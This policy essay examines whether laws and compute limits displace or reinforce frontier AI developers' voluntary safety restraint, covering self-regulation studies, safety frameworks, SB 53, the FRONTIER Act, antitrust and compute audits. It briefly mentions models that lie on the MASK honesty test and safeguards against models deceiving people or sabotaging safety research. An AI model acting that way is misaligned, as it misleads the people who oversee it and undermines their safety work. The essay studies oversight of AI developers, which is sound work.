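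The nuclear analyst Devanney gives more credit to insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators effectively insure one another against a major accident, so each has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. A plant outside INPO would also find it nearly impossible to get coverage. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because in both accounts a member that ignores INPO risks much more than embarrassment.

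The regulator may have been less strict than this suggests. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, reported in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that at least 62 plants still lacked some high-priority safety improvements, even though the commission had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. Perhaps a regulator can support self-regulation with a few credible interventions even if it neglects much of its other work. INPO is also only one case, and no one can know how safe American reactors would have become without it.

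Responsible Care later moved closer to INPO's model. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs need pressure from outside the industry, such as the threat of government regulation, and an impartial check on whether members comply.

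### Inspections that make companies keep their promises

If outside pressure makes self-regulation work, a mandate could reinforce voluntary promises even when it doesn't mention them. The best direct test is Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had committed to self-regulation later improved their compliance.

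Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

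The second finding seems to conflict with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a stronger threat produces more voluntary action. Both could be right, because a threat may persuade more companies to make promises, including some that never intend to do much to keep them. Segerson and Miceli assume that companies keep their agreements, so their model can't account for this. The two studies also concern different threats, since a possible law for a whole industry puts less direct pressure on a company than a regulator who is about to penalize it.

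In Short and Toffel's study, regulators chose which facilities to inspect and managers chose whether to make a commitment, so differences between the facilities could explain some of the pattern. The pattern still suggests judging a developer's promise by whether anyone is inspecting the company, what pressure it was under when it made the promise, and how well it has kept earlier ones.

### Which conditions hold among frontier developers

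The studies suggest six things to check when a government proposes a compute limit:

| | Displacement is more likely if | Reinforcement is more likely if | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | It is small and looks like the worst that can happen | The expected penalty is greater than the gain from racing, and can increase | A lead may be worth billions, so the penalty would have to be very large |
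| Level of the limit | Careful developers have room to move up to it | It is below what most developers would have chosen | The richest developers could move up to almost any limit |
| Rivals | Some are outside the rule | All are covered and can confirm that the others comply | A US law would not directly bind Chinese developers |
| Next law | The new law looks final | A stricter law remains likely | The Trump administration largely resists binding rules |
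| Outside checks | Companies assess themselves | Informed outsiders inspect, and a regulator can act on what they find | Some outsiders have access, but no US regulator can stop a training run |
| Shared damage | Each company suffers only for its own failures | One company's failure hurts the rest | Reputations overlap, but the companies don't insure one another |

Most of the conditions for displacement hold, at least for a loose, US-only limit. If Congress capped training well above what the most careful developers planned to use, and set a fine that the largest companies could easily pay, it would probably weaken some of the existing restraint. The effect might be small, because there is little voluntary restraint on the size of training runs. The recent slowdowns concerned when and how securely companies trained their models, but included no lasting limit on compute.

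A law would also displace some kinds of restraint more easily than others. OpenAI would have to fix security flaws like those behind its September pause regardless of any legal limits on compute. Anthropic's six-week delay would be easier to displace because no incident forced it. If a law required a shorter delay, Anthropic's shareholders could ask why the company was waiting longer than required.

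The conditions for reinforcement are only partly met. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete directly, whereas most nuclear operators in the 1980s had regional monopolies. Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and the companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire auditors. So far, these arrangements resemble INPO's inspections without the regulator backing them. Developers that sell in Europe face some outside pressure, though, because the European Commission can demand changes to a model or recall it.

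Shared damage may be the easiest condition to overestimate. An accident caused by one company's model could lead to restrictions on every AI company, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, and Responsible Care still didn't make its members improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of fixing the problem. AI companies could do the same, for example by publishing more about safety without changing how they train their models.

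The threat of stricter law is probably the condition that could change fastest. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Developers may therefore think a federal compute cap is unlikely for two years and have less reason to restrain themselves to avoid one. A serious accident could change their minds within weeks. Nuclear operators founded INPO in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident.

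## What AI laws since 2023 have done to voluntary restraint

Since 2023, governments have made several rules for frontier AI developers, and companies have had time to respond, so the evidence is no longer limited to analogies such as day-care centers and chemical plants. None of these rules caps compute. They mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. They are only indirect evidence about caps, because a company may accept a duty to write reports and still resist a limit on what it can train.

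### The 2023 dispute over safety frameworks

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, people who worry about AI risk were already arguing about whether such frameworks would lead to regulation or replace it. They called these frameworks responsible scaling policies.

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents them as a first step that companies could take themselves and as a testbed for later rules. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards worked, and regulators could then adopt those and hire the people who had run them. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it reworded the page because some readers feared that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

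Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the original idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that frameworks would make regulation easier by showing legislators what companies could already do and making serious precautions seem more legitimate. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He also thought governments should already be acting, and suggested they might limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models grows, a kind of compute cap.

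Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, described the path to regulation in more detail in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Companies would promise to stop when their models gained certain abilities, and governments would turn those promises into law. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and the other 20% were racing ahead. He also thought companies would agree more easily to limits on future models than on the ones they were already selling.

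In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, objects that the frameworks don't state how much risk is acceptable, so policymakers can't easily tell a strict one from a weak one. Campos expected companies to push for the weak version, arguing that a pause was unrealistic, and thought policymakers would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing AI down. Campos wanted every framework to carry a notice that governments should not adopt it as policy.

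Both sides therefore expected frameworks to influence the law, and disagreed mainly about what would happen next. One defender replied to Campos that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators chances to strengthen a weak first law. Campos doubted there was time, since aviation safety standards had taken decades, and "crashes after crashes," to improve.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford also uses aviation to support voluntary commitments, noting that airlines adopted safety practices before regulators required them. But Wildeford, too, warns that AI may be moving too fast for this process.

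### After the 2023 executive order ended

After President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs or safety test results. Voluntary restraint should then have increased if the order had been displacing it, and decreased if the order had been reinforcing it.

AI developers at first made more voluntary commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, all published safety frameworks around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Google DeepMind updated its own. More than half of the companies with frameworks by November had announced them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

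In May 2024, while the order was still in force, companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. The order happened to be revoked about three weeks before that deadline. The deadline explains the timing more simply than an end to displacement would, so the episode is not evidence of either displacement or reinforcement. It does show that companies didn't abandon safety testing as soon as the federal duty ended. It is harder to know whether they kept giving the government the information the order had required, because those reports were not public.

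Some companies loosened other commitments within three months of the revocation. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk and added its clause about rivals. Wildeford recounts that Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The order had required neither commitment, so its revocation can't directly explain these changes.

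A new government can also affect restraint by changing which laws companies expect. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it gave "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons. That fits the theory that companies restrain themselves less when they think a law is unlikely. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time, and that he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the old design. Even if politics did matter, this wouldn't be displacement, because the cause would be the absence of a rule.

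### The EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act leaves out most of the details of how developers should assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that supplies them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies don't have to sign the code. Those that do can use it to show they comply with the Act, and the others have to show this some other way.

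OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code may have helped get xAI to finish its framework. The company published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the full version, and published it in August, a few weeks after signing the code. The framework set an unusually clear limit, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok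 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. So even if the code led xAI to publish a framework, the framework doesn't seem to have held back the next release.

Google's policy changed in a way that matches the code more closely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, lists four dangers that a developer must always assess: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or self-replicating AI that year.

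If Google added manipulation to its framework because of the European code, the change was compliance rather than voluntary restraint, since Google added only what the code requires. Google may also have acted because its models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI signed the same code but had removed manipulation from its own framework three months earlier. A company can meet its European duties in a separate document, so its voluntary framework may not show what the code has changed.

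One change looks more like displacement. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy specified safeguards for two levels of ability beyond its current models. According to GovAI, it now does so for only one, and METR's template also calls for at least one. Anthropic therefore went from exceeding the apparent minimum to just meeting it, as we would expect under displacement. But the company had another reason for the change, because it had found planning safeguards so far ahead "overly rigid" and had struggled to define the higher levels since 2023. We can't separate these explanations without a similar company outside the code's reach for comparison. Overall, then, the European evidence points to some compliance, but not clearly to either displacement or reinforcement.

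### California makes safety frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 is a better test because it applies directly to the frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists its main duties. Only large developers must publish a framework, and they must follow it. The law also requires developers to post a report before offering a new model to outsiders, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

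California legislators deliberately started from what companies already did. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the law's finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company doesn't need a new kind of report if the documents it already publishes with each model contain the required information. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

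For such companies, the law mainly changes what happens if they stop. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it openly dropped its own commitment to pause. SB 53 didn't prevent this because the commitment was in a document that Anthropic had kept separate from its legal compliance document.

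### Anthropic's legal and voluntary policies

Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic called the plan the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

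Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy. The main differences are:

| Subject | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Voluntary policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can California penalize a breach? | Yes | No |
| Hacking | Covered | Not covered |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered; Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections |
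| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI | Covered, along with loss of control | Covered; Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities and its monitoring |
| Automated AI research | Not among the main risks Anthropic lists | Has its own threshold |
| Link between abilities and safeguards | Defines levels of risk, but with no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Some safeguards promised unconditionally; stricter ones only recommended for the whole industry |
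| Theft of model weights | Describes how Anthropic protects them | Keeps the current security standard; a higher one is only recommended for the industry |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more dangers than its voluntary policy but, if Gallagher is right, commits the company to less on each of them. The framework includes hacking and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy in February 2026.

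California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the state can penalize a company for breaking its framework but the law sets few minimum standards for what the framework must promise. Zvi concludes that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to. Gallagher says an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the legal document to be easy to satisfy.

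A precise promise carries limited legal risk, however, because a company may change its framework as long as it follows the version in force. Anthropic could have put its full voluntary policy into the legal document and revised both together. It may have chosen not to because it would then have had to be more careful about following every detail.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the law probably wasn't the main cause. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started some seven months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards, according to GovAI.

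Anthropic's removal of hacking and nuclear risks is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have thought it no longer needed to cover them voluntarily once its legal document did. In that case, the law would have displaced a written commitment without necessarily changing what Anthropic does. GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no explanation and suggests the company may no longer consider these risks likely to be catastrophic. Hacking had also never been a full category in the old policy, only an ability that Anthropic was still assessing.

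Anthropic's regular risk reports are the best candidate for a case where the law has reinforced voluntary restraint. They contain roughly the same kind of information that developers must give officials under SB 53 and the EU code, but Anthropic publishes them, with some redactions. Once a company has to do this work for regulators, publishing it takes little extra effort. But Anthropic had already written an early version in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, and had found it useful. It also introduced the reports partly to make up for its weaker promises. The law may therefore have made the reports easier to produce without being the reason Anthropic produces them.

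### An alleged breach by OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released it without the extra safeguards its framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

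OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. Calvin, the advocate for AI regulation, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

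California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. As of early December 2026, no public decision or penalty in the case is known. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour.

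Google faced a similar complaint that month. It released a much-improved version of its Deep Think system on February 12 and told the Midas Project that tests of an older model covered it. Google also said it had done further safety tests, but it did not publish safety information for a new model until a week later. Gallagher infers that the improved Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

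These cases don't suggest that legislation has displaced or reinforced voluntary restraint. OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before SB 53 existed, and xAI had stretched its framework in much the same way in 2025, before any such law applied in California. But the state's response could still affect restraint. If California never acts on complaints like these, other developers may conclude that they too will face few consequences, much as parents in Haifa may have inferred from a small fine that the day-care center was lenient. Developers would also have more reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since OpenAI's defense depends on vague wording.

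A second law of this kind, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Developers will have to decide again which promises to make legally binding.

### From opposing SB 1047 to asking for binding rules

Companies also affect restraint by lobbying over what the law will require. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and keep the ability to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led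 to the much narrower SB 53.

This was part of a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that up to June 2026, the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Campos predicted something close to this, but METR's supporters would also expect it from a first step, so the pattern can't settle the dispute. It also doesn't show that frameworks weakened the laws. SB 1047 also relied on written safety plans, and without any existing practice to copy, legislators might have passed nothing. Karnofsky says he had hoped that voluntary practices would be the minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and accepted that they might be the best available if it was weak. So far, the second has mostly happened.

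Some companies then began to ask for stricter laws. In March 2026 GovAI argued that Anthropic supported regulation less strongly than its own reasoning implied, because a company that says it can't act alone should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei wrote in his June essay proposing compulsory outside tests that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He had earlier backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because he thought the risks were too unclear for stricter ones.

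By September several of Anthropic's rivals also supported binding federal oversight, according to the opinion blog AI Central, which adds that OpenAI reversed its opposition to California safety bills. But on September 29 the companies signed the White House accord, which AI Central describes as weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded. The accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and had no deadlines when they signed it. It suggests that governments might later turn its measures into law, in which case the signers would have helped write rules they already met.

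Companies may have changed their position because their models became more dangerous. Amodei says the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers were no longer hypothetical. AI agents from several companies later broke into real systems. Developers may also want assurance that their rivals will face the same limits, or prefer a moderate law now to a harsh one after an accident.

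Critics suspect that large developers want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. AI Central reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) argues more generally that high compliance costs can favor established companies, and adds that Amodei has a financial stake in the debate.

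The details of Anthropic's proposal only partly support this suspicion. According to Anthropic (2026), it would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That exempts most startups, but a mid-sized company that crossed one of these thresholds would find compliance harder than Anthropic would. Frazier notes that startups also dispute that similar exemptions in state laws spare them the cost.

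A developer's position on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, is a more revealing test, because a developer that wanted a weak federal law to protect it from the states would support it. The White House proposed preemption in March 2026, and Gallagher notes that the proposal offered no federal requirement for safety frameworks in return. Amodei opposes preemption for most frontier safety rules. Zvi quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be offering a weak law mainly to avoid stronger ones. What the other developers would accept is less clear.

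Asking for a law isn't restraint, so the change in lobbying is neither displacement nor reinforcement. It does count in favor of the prediction that frameworks would lead to regulation, since Anthropic, which published the first one, now wants to go well beyond it. But the most important step in Hubinger's plan has not happened. A reader who reviewed the plan in early 2025 thought it looked worse than in 2023, because too few companies had reasonable policies and governments seemed unlikely to enforce them. Nearly two years later, no American law requires a developer to stop training when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

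## How to combine a binding limit with voluntary restraint

A binding limit can preserve or remove companies' reasons to hold back further, depending on a few drafting choices. Two texts from 2026 differ on those choices.

The first is the November essay in which Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them:

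1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when staff start using it, as well as at release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
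5. Regulators can block models that reach set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The second text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has not become law. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training, and would divide their developers into three tiers:

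| Tier | Finances over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | A safety report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a verifier that the government licenses |

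Both texts would let officials stop a training run, so writing them involved the same choices as writing a compute cap, though neither contains one. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, and the bill uses compute only to decide whom it covers.

### A federal minimum or a single national rule

A company can't train a different model for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the whole country. This is the main practical argument for federal preemption. The argument against it is that states can act when Congress doesn't, and that the threat of a stricter state law gives companies a reason to do more than federal law requires.

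The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and apply general laws to developers. A state cap on training compute doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas, so a court might uphold one. A court would probably strike down a state rule requiring developers to get outside approval before training.

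A June draft from the same sponsors would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. The July bill covers fewer subjects but sets no end date. An end date helps prevent displacement because companies still have to worry about what states will do once they regain their powers.

Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. However, Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. It also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, regardless of its essays. Amodei's essay is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would accept than it looks.

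A law also has to leave room for companies to promise more than the minimum. Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since breaking their own framework could cost them up to $1 million a day for each violation. To counter this, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' frameworks were adequate.

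Another option, not found in either text, is to treat the minimum and the extra promises differently. The government could fine companies for falling below the minimum, but let them register stricter promises whose only legal effect is that a company must announce any weakening 60 days ahead. Companies would then risk little by promising more, and outsiders would have time to object before a promise was weakened.

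### Whether compliance should protect a company from lawsuits

Suppose extra safety testing costs a company $30 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would cost the company $10 billion in damages, the testing saves it

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

on average, so the company gains by doing it. Now suppose the law doesn't require this testing and protects any company that meets the legal minimum from lawsuits. The company saves nothing by testing more, so it stops at the minimum. A legal shield of this kind is one of the surest ways to cause displacement.

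The case for a liability shield is that companies would know in advance what they have to do, and a jury couldn't decide after an accident that they should have done something else. A compromise is to let courts treat compliance as evidence of care but not proof. Amodei rejects a shield, and Zvi strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Lawsuits can't replace a limit, though, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

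The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers broad protection from liability but gives developers none. Someone harmed by a model could sue its verifier only over a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Without such protection, a firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment might refuse to risk a billion-dollar claim. But the protection also means that a verifier loses less by being lenient. The government could still revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and this may be a sufficient penalty for a firm whose only business is verification.

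### How competitors can lawfully slow down together

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Courts could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety motive probably wouldn't save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

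Companies already have some lawful options. Each can slow down on its own, because this part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all, since antitrust law generally doesn't cover lobbying. They can also fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, which Holland & Knight thinks a court would see very differently from a collective slowdown. Amodei accepted in his September essay that companies may need a government mediator or a waiver for anything stronger. OpenAI published a rival plan within hours of the November essay. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role, so companies following it would have to deal with the antitrust problem directly.

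Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out one form of joint slowdown in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work.
3. The other developers learn of this and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the ability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they meet set safety thresholds.

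The third step matters most. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when a test finds a dangerous ability in A's model that takes two months to make safe. If A pauses alone, its lead shrinks to one month. If B pauses too, A keeps its three-month lead and has less reason to hide the test result. B has more reason to complain, since another company's model caused the delay, but it may still agree if it expects its own model to fail the same test soon.

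Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The last column applies Holland & Knight's analysis to them:

| Version | How developers commit | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, if the decisions are really independent |
| Agreement | They agree to pause when any model fails | High without a waiver |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they agree to pause if any fails | Probably still high, because they have an agreement |
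| Law | The law requires the tests and the pauses | Low, because each company is obeying the law |

A developer can also promise to stop if its rivals are legally required to stop too. Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, argued in *Same Song, New Ticker* that an earlier Anthropic pledge, which depended on every rival's cooperation, "never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse. That objection is fair when a promise depends on rivals' goodwill, but it is weaker when the condition is a law, because a legislature can bind every domestic company at once.

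Congress could let developers file conditional promises of restraint with an agency and exempt the filings from antitrust law. The promises might take effect once developers with 90% of frontier training compute had filed, so a company that filed early wouldn't be bound if too few others followed. The Paris climate agreement had a similar condition and took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. A single company with more than 10% of the compute could still block the scheme by not filing, so the agency would need the power to bind holdouts.

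### Who checks the companies

Embedded evaluators, licensed auditors and a government agency can all do this work. They differ in who chooses them, what they may see and what happens when they find a problem.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is the most detailed example of embedded evaluation so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it can share the designs when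 the stakes justify it.

Anthropic can't veto what the evaluator METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

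A separate METR review shows how much redactions matter. For 11 weeks until late October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR was able to publish its unwelcome finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

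In May, METR published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, so the evaluators seem willing to criticize the company. Their small number is a bigger worry. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic also chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

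The FRONTIER Act would take some of these decisions away from the largest companies. Licensed verifiers would see each company's unredacted records and report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were enough.

Two weaknesses remain. First, each company would still choose its own verifier, so lenient verifiers might attract more business. An agency could avoid this by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on developers. Second, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure major diseases could justify a very large risk. A fixed maximum risk would be stricter, but assessors would struggle to estimate whether a company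 had exceeded it.

Outside checks cost money, so one objection is that the rules favor the leading companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who argues that when rules apply only to companies with large legal teams, those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

Size tiers partly answer this objection. If audits and reports cost every covered company $20 million a year, they would add 6% to the AI spending of a company at the bottom of the bill's "large" tier, which spends about $333 million a year, and 0.6% at the bottom of the "very large" tier. A startup that spends $50 million a year is in neither tier. The objection therefore applies mainly to mid-sized challengers and has little relevance to most startups, and a drafter could weaken it by making the levy proportional to spending. A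 compute cap would also restrict the leaders most, since they can afford the largest training runs.

### Checking a compute limit

Each way of checking compute misses something:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips a company has bought or rented | Smuggled chips, or what any chip was used for |
| Data center inspection | The number of chips on site, how they are connected and how much power they draw | Hidden sites, or what the chips did last month |
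| Workload audits | Whether chips were training a model or serving customers, and for how long | Work at undeclared sites, or work missing from falsified logs |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records and plans to evade the rule | Anything that no one with knowledge of it reports |

The methods work better together. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100 chips and one training run of 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. At 40% of peak speed, its chips could have done about 3 × 10^26 FLOP that quarter. An auditor would ask how the company used the other two-thirds of that capacity. If customer traffic and smaller experiments don't account for it, the company may have trained something it didn't declare.

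METR has already used a developer's internal records in a similar way. It was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Embedded evaluators who can't see a model's design may not know how many parameters (N) it uses for each token. In that case they couldn't check a compute total with the formula 6 × N × D, but they could still check it by counting chips and hours.

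California relied mainly on the approach in the last row of the table. Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 shortly before the final votes, so catching a company that broke its own policy depended almost entirely on an insider speaking up, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out at the time.

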